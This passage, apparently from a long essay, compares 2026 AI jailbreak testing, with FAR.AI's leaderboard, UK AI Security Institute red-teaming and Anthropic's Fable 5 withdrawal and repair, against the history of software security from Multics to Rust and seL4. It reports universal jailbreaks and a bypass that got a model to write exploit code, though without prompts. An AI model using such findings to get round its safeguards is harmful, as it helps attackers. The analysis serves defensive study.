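Altogether they found 448 universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and 249 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The $14,000 comes from FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), and is a statistical lower limit, because an average cost can't be calculated without any successes. All the costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software.

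Companies often patch the exact wording of widely circulated attacks, so Timm and colleagues rewrote the techniques instead of copying them. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the rewritten versions, which suggests that their defences cover whole techniques as well as particular prompts. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the companies' previous models, also had no universal jailbreaks in this test. Timm and colleagues attribute the results to more than a year of work on layered safeguards. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol was about as easy to jailbreak as GPT-5.5 when its other safeguards were absent, which supports the emphasis on layers.

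A newer model is not always harder to break. The red-teamer found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in the other four domains Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more. Whatever its maker did to prevent biology jailbreaks did not carry over to explosives or cyberattacks.

The zero for biology may also overstate the improvement. Timm and colleagues used a language model to grade the answers, and when people checked a sample, the grader had missed about a third of the successful biology attacks. At that rate, an attack that worked every time would appear to work on only about 67 per cent of requests, below the threshold of 75. The same kind of grader had found ten jailbreaks that met the threshold on Grok 4.3, so the number probably fell, though perhaps not to zero. Over all five domains the grader missed 24 per cent of successes and rarely counted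 a failed attack as a success, so the other counts are probably too low as well.

The attacker made a large difference even when the components were the same. On Grok 4.5, 77 per cent of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3 per cent of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46 and 1.8 per cent. This resembles the pattern Schell described, although here the expert mostly exploited the same weaknesses more effectively rather than finding new kinds.

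FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards along with the leaderboard. It requires that no known or easily discovered version of these techniques reliably gets usable help with the weapons or attacks in the test. A model that fails lacks defences that other companies already use, but one that passes may still be insecure, because the test leaves out attacks that repeatedly query a model and adjust to its replies. Timm and colleagues considered these too expensive to run at that scale, but attacks of this kind broke the 12 defences. OpenAI's figures for prompt injection have the same limitation. Resistance to one set of known attacks rose from 42 per cent for GPT-5.1 to 91 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but this is little evidence of resistance to attacks outside the set.

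Even so, the results impressed people who had expected less. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI and co-wrote the report, had studied attacks on AI models for a decade and was fairly pessimistic about defences until recently, according to his interview with The Cognitive Revolution, *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*

### Why GPT-5.6 Sol passed one test and failed another

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a 40-fold difference in effort between two models released six months apart, for some kinds of harmful request. Xander Davies said in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about this work, that the time had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models. The Institute still found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. General ability explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in how well models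 resisted attack, so Davies credits the gains to deliberate engineering rather than smarter models.

A simple calculation shows how much repair such a gain might require. Suppose a model has 1,000 weaknesses, all equally easy to find, and an expert needs 10 minutes on average to find the first. If n weaknesses remain after repairs, the average time becomes

10 × 1,000 / n minutes

Repairing one weakness adds less than a second to the average time an expert needs to find another. To raise that average to 7 hours, the developer has to repair 976 weaknesses and leave only 24. Repairing them one jailbreak at a time would be slow, so a gain this large suggests that each repair removed many weaknesses, or that the developer added a new layer that covered them. Real weaknesses are not equally easy to find, so if the developer removes the easiest ones first, fewer repairs produce the same delay.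 But even with only 24 left, an expert still needs less than a day on average to find one.

Later tests by the Institute also took hours rather than weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the Institute's experts found a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.5 to help with cyberattacks after six hours of work. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but the Institute could not verify the final version. GPT-5.5 is one of the models on which Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak.

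Over several rounds, the Institute reported jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI improved the system. According to OpenAI's system card, the Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as searching for vulnerabilities and developing exploits. By the release in July 2026, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the reported jailbreaks, but the Institute expected more testing to find similar ones.

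OpenAI had also used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on A100 graphics processors to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. The best one let the model solve 10 per cent of the tasks in a hacking benchmark despite the safeguards. After OpenAI repaired the safeguards, the model solved none with the same jailbreak. OpenAI can therefore stop an attack it knows about, but the Institute's results show that stopping known attacks had not yet made new ones hard for experts to find.

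The automated search also casts doubt on one defence of patching, which is that even a successful attacker might get poor help from a jailbroken model. Cunningham and colleagues had found that two jailbreaks made Claude Opus 4 much worse at answering science questions. But when OpenAI turned off blocking, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0 per cent of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6 per cent without it. The Institute's jailbreaks also seemed to leave the model's abilities intact. Timm and colleagues cite research suggesting that this loss of ability disappears as models become more capable.

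GPT-5.6 Sol could resist all 1,500 of FAR.AI's attacks and still fail in every round with the Institute because the two tests differed. Timm and colleagues tested the model in the week after its release, when OpenAI had already worked on the jailbreaks the Institute had reported. They wrote their attacks in advance, while the Institute's experts could adapt to what they saw. The Institute also had information that an ordinary attacker would lack: the exact wording of the policy, the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and each message's classifier labels as soon as they were assigned. Its experts tried to make the model carry out long hacking tasks, whereas Timm and colleagues asked for written answers.

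Nobody has yet shown how much each of these differences matters. If the Institute's success depended mainly on seeing inside the safeguards, attackers with an ordinary account might need far longer than a few hours. Such knowledge helped Nasr and colleagues defeat a hidden check but was not essential, though that was a single defence. The Institute could test this by giving one team ordinary access and an equally skilled team full access, then comparing how long they take.

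For the same reason, FAR.AI's $14,000 leaderboard figure applies only to someone who tries random combinations of known techniques. It doesn't rule out a cheaper jailbreak by another method. Ten hours of an expert's time, for example, would cost $5,000 even at $500 an hour.

The measurements support a limited form of convergence. Some companies have made common techniques fail and have raised the time an expert needs to break their models from minutes to hours. There is no published evidence that this time has since risen to weeks or months, although the figures come from different models, domains and levels of access. Davies points out that attackers improve along with defences, so a steady time of several hours might mean that better safeguards are holding off better attackers.

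The system card for GPT-5.6 Sol omits the most useful figures, which are the hours that the Institute's experts needed in each successive round. If the time rose from round to round while the testers had the same access, OpenAI's repairs were making new jailbreaks harder to find. If it stayed the same, the repairs may have stopped only the jailbreaks already reported, or the testers may have learned the system as quickly as OpenAI improved it. In each round, adding a second team that had not tested the system before would help to distinguish between these two explanations.

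## One full cycle of jailbreak, withdrawal and return in 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 for nearly three weeks because of a single reported jailbreak. In July, the model resisted all 1,500 of FAR.AI's attacks. The case includes most of the steps in Schell's account of penetrate and patch: a long search by testers, a bypass found by someone else, a repair, and official approval of the result.

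### From release to suspension

Anthropic released the model in two forms on 9 June. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of trusted partners who use it to defend software. Fable 5 has the same weights but went on general sale, with classifiers that look for cyberattacks and other misuse. When a classifier blocks a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) concluded from red-teaming that breaking the cyber safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

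Anthropic later said this red-teaming totalled thousands of hours. The testers included the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff, and none had found a universal jailbreak. At the launch, ITPro quoted the company as saying that a bug bounty of over 1,000 hours had not produced one either.

Researchers at Amazon, which also sells access to Anthropic's models, got past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly discussed the matter with US officials. On 12 June, three days after the release, the government imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals from both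 models, even inside the United States.

A security kernel could enforce such a rule if given each user's nationality, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check that in real time. The order took effect immediately, so Anthropic suspended both models for everyone.

### How serious was the finding?

According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, the government is concerned that a leading model that can be jailbroken into helping with cyberattacks is a national security risk in the wrong hands. This concern is reasonable given Anthropic's claim that its Mythos 5 model finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 has the same abilities, and only its safeguards keep the public from using them.

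Anthropic replied on 12 June that the jailbreak was narrow. The government had given the company only verbal evidence, and the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The few vulnerabilities found in the demonstration were minor and already known, and other public models could find them without any bypass.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, also mentions the exploit code and reports that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model that Anthropic tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had allowed only routine defensive work.

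The comparison is good evidence that Amazon's examples gave attackers nothing new, but it is weaker evidence about the technique. A bypass that works on easy vulnerabilities might also work on hard ones, which other models cannot find. To rule this out, Anthropic would have to try the technique on vulnerabilities that only Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but the tests it describes covered only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report.

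By Anthropic's own definitions, some of this was probably not routine defensive work either. In July Anthropic published a list of what the classifiers should block. It classes fixing simple flaws as benign, and finding vulnerabilities that other tools can find as low-risk. Developing exploits is in a high-risk category that Fable 5 should refuse, although security professionals do it every day. The exploit code seems to belong in that category, but a defender might have written the same code to confirm a bug, so the verdict depends partly on who is asking, as it did with the reports at DEF CON.

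Anthropic's objection to the recall itself is stronger. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to withdraw a model, no leading developer could release any model. This is hard to dispute, because the UK AI Security Institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. Anthropic did accept that governments should be able to block unsafe models, under a transparent process set out in law. According to Anthropic, the order gave no specific reasons, so it is hard to tell whether officials were worried about what Amazon had demonstrated or about what the technique might be used to do next.

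### The repair and its price

Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. In a very small fraction of cases, the model may still give information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested both the new safeguards and the old ones, which had failed to stop Amazon. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers considered both extraordinarily strong.

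On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The 99 per cent applies to one known technique, so it is not evidence about any other. It also means little without the rate of false alarms, since a classifier that blocked every request would stop the technique every time. Anthropic says that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but it doesn't say how much more often. Before the repair, the safeguards activated in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. That figure includes any real misuse and also covers biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model, so it is not a rate of false alarms. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week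 government ban* reports that users had found the model too restrictive even before the change.

Anthropic accepts many of these false alarms on purpose. It sets the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past them still obtains nothing dangerous. It calls this a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic believes the jailbreaks reported by the end of June had reached only the margin or, at worst, ambiguous requests just beyond it.

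When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead, often less well. But Opus 4.8 is one of the models that could find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report and write the exploit code. If the finding was as routine as Anthropic says, the repair prevented little harm, because it sends such requests to a model that can do the same work. The repair did, however, help to get the controls lifted.

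### Scoring a jailbreak

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to rate the severity of a jailbreak, and what counted as one was also disputed. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that in the days after the launch, an AI hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, and Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak.

In July Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it was working on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Graders score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has, how many different attacks it works for, how much effort is needed to turn it into a real attack, and how easily he could obtain it. They add the scores to get a provisional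 level, which they may raise but not lower. They might raise it, for example, if a narrow jailbreak revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, or if there was no quick way to repair the safeguards.

If the jailbreak gives an attacker nothing beyond what his existing tools can do, the scoring stops and the level is 0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find it then, when no other tool could, would have been severe. Today every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak would score 0.

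Amazon's finding would also score 0 under this rule, if Anthropic's comparison with other models holds for everything the technique can do. The draft therefore builds Anthropic's main argument from June into the scale. The argument is reasonable for a single jailbreak, because an attacker who can get the same help elsewhere gains nothing from the jailbreak. But a jailbreak's score then depends on what other companies release. If one developer sold a very capable model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of everyone else's models could score lower, even though the public would be in more danger.

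In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, released the first version of a similar framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* calls Anthropic's draft "strikingly similar", but the site could not confirm that Anthropic had helped write the Forum's framework. The Forum's framework also covers only cyberattacks, and scores each of four factors from 0 to 3.

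| Factor | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing models or tools | About as capable as the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target only | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | Needs a skilled person to steer it | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
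| Ease of discovery | Takes a great deal of money, special access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The first two factors measure severity and the other two likelihood, and together they give a rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most and limits how much the other scores can change the result. A developer should still handle a jailbreak that scores 0, using ordinary policies and security ratings. The Forum invited comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the framework before then.

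Kumari, in *Explained*, says the scale is meant to rank successful jailbreaks so that developers can repair the worst ones first. Anthropic also wants a common scale because governments have no agreed standard for when to act. A score helps developers decide how urgently to repair a known jailbreak, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether a model is safe to sell, because a model with only low-scoring jailbreaks on record might still have a universal one that nobody has reported.

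Anthropic's draft also gives a technique 0 for ease of discovery if a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential. This makes sense only if nobody else knows the technique, and if Schell is right, the developer cannot be sure of that.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, support a shared scale for scoring jailbreaks but object that developers grade jailbreaks of their own models, often by unpublished rules. Developers like to advertise that their models have withstood outside testing, which gives them a reason to understate what the testers found. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to do the grading. Both have a stake in this, since Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, and Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself.

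### The comparison with Schell's account

Schell would have recognized some of this. Amazon's researchers found a way past safeguards that others had already tested for thousands of hours. It is unclear how long they needed, or whether they had used the model before its release, so the case doesn't show that the earlier testers were careless. Anthropic then trained a classifier against the reported technique, a fix that resembles MIT's narrow repair to Multics.

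However, Amazon did not refute Anthropic's claims, whereas the Air Force's break-ins showed that Honeywell was wrong to call Multics secure enough. Anthropic had said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak and that narrow ones existed for every safeguard in the industry. A narrow bypass is consistent with both statements, though it is harder to reconcile with the claim that the safeguards were extremely difficult to break.

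The authorities also reacted very differently. In the 1970s, the US military chose GCOS for a command and control system after tiger teams had repeatedly broken into it. In 2026, the US government forced a company to withdraw a product over a finding that the company considered trivial. None of the six red-teaming exercises that Feffer and colleagues compared had stopped a release, so it was unusual for people to lose access to a model because of a discovered flaw.

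The repair was also much faster. Honeywell took about six months just to find the cause of one of the Multics break-ins, whereas Anthropic had a new classifier in service within three weeks of the order. Because Anthropic runs Fable 5 for its customers, it could protect all of them by changing its own system, without anyone having to install anything.

Such speed also depends on whether a developer is willing to act. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak of Grok to its maker, xAI, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Anthropic, by contrast, repaired Fable 5 while it could not sell the model.

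Anthropic was also fairly open about the episode. It described the finding in general terms, admitted that the repair would block more harmless work, and started a public programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that anyone can submit a report without signing a confidentiality agreement, publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and warn other companies whose models have the same weakness. The programme pays nothing, whereas Anthropic's paid bounty for jailbreaks involving biological and chemical weapons forbids participants to disclose even repaired jailbreaks without the company's consent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the greater openness on cyberattacks to outside pressure rather than a difference in risk.

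Schell's central prediction was that the next team would also break in. FAR.AI failed to, but it wrote its attacks in advance, and one round of repair is not enough to test the prediction. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose publishing, for each model, how many jailbreaks people report, how severe they are and how long the repairs take. A few years of these figures could show whether serious jailbreaks are becoming rarer, as long as the number of people looking for them has not fallen.

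## How mainstream computer security improved without verified kernels

Makers of ordinary software went on penetrating and patching after the Air Force stopped its kernel programme in 1976, so ordinary software already has decades of the kind of figures that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want for jailbreaks. A few engineers built the kind of kernel Schell wanted. Karger and Schell describe one for the VAX computer that could support a full commercial operating system, and another, GEMSOS, that was used on the open internet. Engineers designed both for Class A1, the highest grade in the US government's security criteria, which required a formally verified design. Neither reached the mass market. Vendors said customers would not pay for such assurance, while customers said no mainstream vendor had offered it.

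### Weaker than Multics

In their 2002 retrospective, Karger and Schell wrote that security "has gotten worse, not better". They judged that the products then on sale, even those with added security features, were weaker than Multics, which they had accepted only for a closed group of cleared users. Many of these products were exposed to the open internet, and people with no training had to administer their own machines. They also worried about the size of the software. In 1973 the most privileged part of Multics took up about 628 kilobytes, which seemed very large at the time. A single security module for Linux, with its example policy, took up about 1,767 kilobytes, not counting Linux itself.

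Karger and Schell could think of four explanations for why people relied on such systems. The systems might be more secure than they seemed, the attackers less capable or less motivated, or the information less valuable, or people might be unwilling or unable to see that they needed something much better. They clearly favoured the last explanation, and considered it unthinkable that another thirty years would pass without either terrible computer disasters or the adoption of the technology they recommended.

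This was an expert comparison of designs, and they gave no figures for how often anyone broke into either kind of system. They did cite the published list of Multics flaws, which contained almost no buffer overflows, though these were among the most common ways to break into a computer in 2002. If a program written in C sets aside 100 slots for a list, numbered 0 to 99, and mistakenly writes to slot 100, nothing in the language checks for this, so the program may overwrite whatever it keeps next to the list. An attacker who controls what it writes can sometimes take over the program. The Multics programmers mostly used PL/I, in which every piece of text has a maximum length and the program cuts off anything longer.

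Buffer overflows are one type of memory error, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not. Much of the later improvement in mainstream security came from making memory errors rarer or harder to exploit.

### Fewer mistakes, and less damage from each

In January 2002 Bill Gates told Microsoft's staff to put security ahead of new features. The company halted work on Windows for about two months while its developers took security training and reviewed their code. By 2004 it required a fixed procedure, the Security Development Lifecycle, for most of its products. Designers had to list the ways an attacker might misuse a feature, programmers had to avoid functions that often caused errors, and a security team reviewed the product before release.

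This made it normal for a large software company to look for flaws before selling a product, but it did not eliminate the most common kind. Williams-King and colleagues, citing Microsoft's 2019 figures among others, put memory errors at about 70 per cent of all vulnerabilities reported each year. The figure shows that training and review had not made memory errors rare compared with other flaws, though Microsoft's effort may still have reduced the number of both.

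Exploit mitigations leave the mistake in the program but make it harder for attackers to use. Many attacks that exploit memory errors put the attacker's instructions where the program expects data, then get the processor to run them. If the operating system marks that memory as non-executable, the processor will not run them. Multics had this protection, and Karger and Schell considered it very effective. Many other systems did not use the equivalent feature of their processors until shortly before 2002, and Windows gained it in 2004.

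Attackers can get around this by reusing instructions already in the program, but they have to know where those instructions are. Address randomisation loads parts of the program at unpredictable places in memory. If there are 65,536 equally likely places and the system chooses again after every failed attempt, guessing takes 65,536 attempts on average. Most wrong guesses crash the program, which the owner may notice. However, a second flaw that reveals one address may remove the need to guess.

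Williams-King and colleagues are pessimistic about such measures, saying that decades of work on securing C and C++ had little success and that no effective defence has survived further scrutiny from attackers. A mitigation can still defeat a particular flaw completely. Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, describes a buffer overflow that Google discovered in an image-decoding library before the library's public release. Android's memory allocator, the code that hands out memory to programs, puts forbidden areas around certain blocks. The overflow would have run into one of these areas and crashed the program, so nobody could have exploited it on a phone with that allocator. Google still had to persuade some of its partners to use the allocator on their phones.

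Sandboxing and privilege separation limit what an attacker gains by taking over part of a program. Google's Chrome browser, for example, has interpreted web pages in a separate process with few rights since its release in 2008. To open a file, that process must send a request to a more trusted process, which can deny it. This resembles a reference monitor, but nobody has proved that the trusted process, or the operating system beneath it, is correct.

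The attacker then often needs two flaws, one to take over the confined part and another to get out. Help Net Security's *Google fixes actively exploited Android vulnerability (CVE-2025-48595)* (2026) describes a flaw of the second kind. It could give an attacker complete control of a phone, most likely through a malicious app that the owner had been tricked into installing. Google thought someone might already be using it against selected targets.

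### Finding flaws and delivering repairs

Fuzzing automates part of what a tiger team does. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs, such as damaged image files, and records which ones crash it. Engineers then look for the mistake behind each crash. Google says its free fuzzing service had helped open-source projects find and fix more than 10,000 vulnerabilities by August 2023. Fuzzing works best on mistakes that cause a visible failure, such as memory errors. It has almost no chance of finding a trap door that only a long password triggers, so it does not resolve Schell's complaint about planted flaws.

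Bug bounties pay outsiders to report flaws to the maker. The best comparison is in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues. They compared the Firefox browser, which has a bounty programme, with the operating system OpenBSD, using the first nine years of data for each. A Firefox vulnerability lasted 549 days on average before it was fixed, and an OpenBSD vulnerability 1,227 days. Firefox started with far more known flaws per line of code, but that number fell faster than OpenBSD's. Shi and colleagues give the bounty some of the credit. However, Firefox also had more users, more developers and more frequent releases, and flaws in an operating system may be harder to find, so the comparison cannot show how much the bounty contributed.

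Most bounties come with coordinated disclosure, in which the finder keeps a flaw secret while the maker prepares a patch. Google tells Android phone makers about each flaw at least a month before it publishes its monthly bulletin. Shi and colleagues found that patches for Firefox were almost always ready when the flaws became public. In open-source projects, however, a patch may appear in the public code weeks or months before the announcement, and attackers who watch the code can work out what it fixes.

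A repair protects only people who install it. With automatic updates, owners no longer have to hear about a patch and fetch it themselves, which is probably why repairs now reach many computers within days. But someone still has to supply the update. Cybernews' *Millions of Android phones face massive hacking risk* (2026) reports that 43.6 per cent of active Android devices run versions for which security support has ended. With nearly 4 billion users, that would be about 1.7 billion devices. Owners of newer phones still have to wait for the manufacturer to adapt and send each patch, and some cheap models may never get it.

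### Does finding flaws use them up?

Searching for flaws makes software safer in the long run only if it leaves noticeably fewer for attackers to find. In the 2004 workshop paper *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla doubted that it did. When a researcher reports a flaw, the maker publishes a patch, and criminals learn of the flaw and attack everyone who has not installed it. If the researcher had kept quiet, perhaps nobody else would ever have found the flaw.

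Let C_pub be the cost of the attacks that follow publication, and C_priv the extra cost if criminals find the flaw first and use it secretly for a while. Let p be the probability that somebody else will find it. Rescorla assumed, in favour of publishing, that this somebody would always be a criminal. Publishing then reduces the expected cost only if

p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If secret attacks do half as much damage as public ones, p has to be above two thirds, and if they do a tenth as much, above 91 per cent. When a program has a huge number of flaws and people find them in random order, p is tiny and publishing does harm.

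Rescorla therefore tried to measure whether the stock of flaws was shrinking. He found no reliable decline in the rate at which people discovered flaws in Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 or Red Hat Linux 7.0. He then grouped flaws from many programs by the year in which they first appeared, from 1997 to 2000. Only the flaws from 1999 showed a clear decline in the rate of discovery. When he combined all 1,391 flaws, using a method he knew would exaggerate any decline, half of them disappeared in about 2.5 years. He could not rule out that there was no decline at all.

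He recommended shifting effort from finding flaws of familiar kinds to recovering from attacks. He also favoured automatic patching, since it would lower C_pub and so strengthen the case for publication. His argument did not cover research into new classes of flaw or automatic ways to find them, which he thought might well be worthwhile.

The database Rescorla used often failed to record when a flaw had entered a program. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter avoided this problem by tracing each flaw through the complete history of OpenBSD's code. They chose OpenBSD partly because its developers had long prioritized security. If even OpenBSD showed no improvement, other systems presumably would not either.

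Their data covered 7.5 years from May 1998 and contained 140 vulnerabilities, 87 of which were already in the first version they studied. People reported 58 of the old flaws in the first half of the period and 28 in the second, a statistically significant fall. In a fitted model, the expected rate fell from one report every 20 days at the start to one every 42 days at the end. An estimated 68 per cent of the old flaws had been found by then, leaving about 40. But progress was slow. It took at least 2.6 years to find half of the old flaws, in a system its developers had audited thoroughly before the study began.

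A fall in reports may also mean that fewer people were looking for flaws. Neither study could measure the searchers' effort or skill. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of people committing security fixes to Mozilla's software changed in proportion to the number of fixes. Ozment and Schechter's result could also understate OpenBSD's improvement, because they counted flaws and did not account for memory protections that made the remaining flaws less harmful.

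Shi and colleagues repeated the OpenBSD study with data up to 2020 and added Firefox from 2011. In both, the number of known vulnerabilities per line of code fell over time. This measure makes recent versions look better than they are, since people have had less time to find their flaws, but the decline over two decades supports Ozment and Schechter. The improvement came from old code in which people had already found many of the mistakes, while newly written code was no less flawed than before.

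OpenBSD and Firefox may also be unusually well maintained. XRDS's *Measuring the Occurrence of Security Bugs through Software Evolution* looked at many projects and found no significant overall rise or fall in security bugs, although some projects showed strong trends up or down. So Schell was right that an attacker can expect to find more flaws, because the number of flaws falls slowly and programmers keep adding new ones, but he was wrong if he meant that repairs never reduce that number.

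The rate at which programmers add new flaws strongly affects how many remain. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, and people find and remove half of any existing set of flaws in 2.5 years, an initial rate of about 277 a year. If programmers add 277 new flaws each year, the program will continue to have about 1,000 despite the searching. If they add none, 250 will remain after five years and about 60 after ten.

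### Taking memory errors out of new code

Google's Android team applied this reasoning to memory errors. It kept and repaired most of the old C and C++ code, but wrote more and more of the new code in Rust, a memory-safe language. If a Rust program tries to write to slot 100 of a list that ends at slot 99, it stops instead of overwriting something else. Rust's compiler also rejects many other memory errors before the program runs. Programmers can no longer make most of these mistakes by accident, so nobody has to find them one at a time.

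The Hacker News (2025), a security news site, reports that memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024. According to Vander Stoep, they made up less than 20 per cent of all Android vulnerabilities for the first time in 2025, compared with an industry norm of 70 per cent. The decline is the clearest measured improvement described here. Patching reduced the flaws in old code and Rust kept programmers from adding as many new ones, but the totals do not show how much each contributed.

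Vander Stoep also compares the languages directly. Android's C and C++ code has historically had about 1,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines. Its roughly 5 million lines of Rust had produced one, the overflow in the image library that Google caught before release. The resulting rate of 0.2 per million lines is very uncertain because it rests on a single case, but even if the true rate were five times higher, it would be about a thousandth of the rate for C and C++. The comparison favours Rust somewhat, because attackers and researchers have had much longer to search the older code.

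Memory-safe languages seem to have helped programmers, although security measures usually slow them down. Google's developers had to roll back medium-sized and large changes about a quarter as often when they wrote them in Rust, and they spent about 25 per cent less time reviewing Rust code. This may explain why memory-safe languages spread in ordinary companies while verified kernels did not.

Rust does not guarantee that a program is secure. About 4 per cent of Android's Rust code is in sections marked "unsafe", where the programmer can do things that the compiler cannot check. Rust also doesn't stop a programmer from giving an app a permission it should not have. Android also still contains old C++ code. The worst flaw in Android's November 2026 update, which could let an attacker take over a phone without any action by its owner, was a buffer overflow in C++ code with a copyright notice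 from 2017.

Having fewer flaws can make other defences much stronger. Three independent layers that each miss 10 per cent of attacks together let through 0.1 per cent, but if flaws are so common that each layer misses 90 per cent, about 73 per cent get through. Vander Stoep similarly argues that when flaws are plentiful, attackers can combine them to defeat an otherwise sound design.

Counts of flaws do not show how hard an attack is. Ozment and Schechter suggest that the cost of finding a vulnerability might be a better measure, and the prices that buyers offer give some idea of that cost. In 2019 Zerodium, a company that bought unpublished flaws, offered up to $2.5 million for a way to take over an Android phone without any action by its owner. Anderson's panel had estimated that breaking into an ordinary system in 1972 cost less than $3,000, or about $18,000 in 2019 money. An offer also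 reflects how much a buyer wants the attack, and a phone is very different from a shared mainframe. Still, a gap this large suggests that the best-defended mass-market products had become far harder to break into than the systems of 1972, though Schell would reply that a government can easily afford $2.5 million.

### A verified kernel, and the argument about bug-free software

Verified kernels did succeed in a niche. In 2009 researchers in Australia finished a machine-checked proof that the C code of seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines, always behaves as specified. The proof implies that the code has no buffer overflows or other memory errors. Later proofs showed that the specification prevents programs from reading or changing one another's data without permission, and that the compiled program matches the C code. These later proofs apply only to certain processors and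 configurations.

The proofs assume that the hardware works correctly, and they do not rule out timing leaks, in which one program learns something from how long another takes. They also cover only the kernel. seL4 has no file system and almost none of the software that controls devices, so its users must supply these as separate programs, which may be full of mistakes. The kernel limits the damage those mistakes can do, as Anderson's panel intended. Using seL4 can be worth the effort for helicopter makers, who know exactly what their computer must do. Someone who wants a general-purpose computer can get Linux for free, though its tens of millions of lines of code are unverified.

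Besides claiming that such kernels confine damage, Schell said from the audience at a computer security conference in December 2013 that the techniques of the 1980s had produced "bug-free software". Cryptosmith's *The "Bug-Free Software" fallacy* (2013), by a member of the panel he was addressing, describes the dispute. Schell argued that a system that had passed a high-assurance evaluation should never need security patches. His examples were Multics, which had reached Class B2 in 1985, and BLACKER, a Class A1 system for protecting military network traffic. Former employees of the National Security Agency (NSA) supported him, saying that the agency had run at least one Multics system for years without patching it.

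The panellist replied that he had worked with two Multics systems. Honeywell had occasionally updated one, and the NSA had added security features to the other before using it. He had also heard from a colleague that BLACKER had passed its evaluation but was not considered safe to deploy. In his view, people call software bug-free when they cannot patch it, then protect it with measures such as guards and restricted connections, which are also patches.

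This evidence is weak on both sides. An occasional update does not show that Multics had a security flaw, adding a feature is different from repairing a flaw, and the story about BLACKER is hearsay. The NSA's years without patches are no better as evidence, because successful attackers tend to keep quiet, as Schell himself had argued. The panellist's stronger argument was that useful software has to change because the world around it does. A proof can show that a program meets its specification, but the owner may later need a different specification.

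### AI systems that search for flaws

In 2026, AI models began to change the search for software flaws. In a programme called Patch the Planet, OpenAI gave the security company Trail of Bits access to its models to look for vulnerabilities in open-source software. OpenAI's Codex Security tool examined dnsmasq, which many home routers use to manage network addresses. It independently identified the faulty code behind four of six vulnerabilities that dnsmasq's developers later fixed in a single release.

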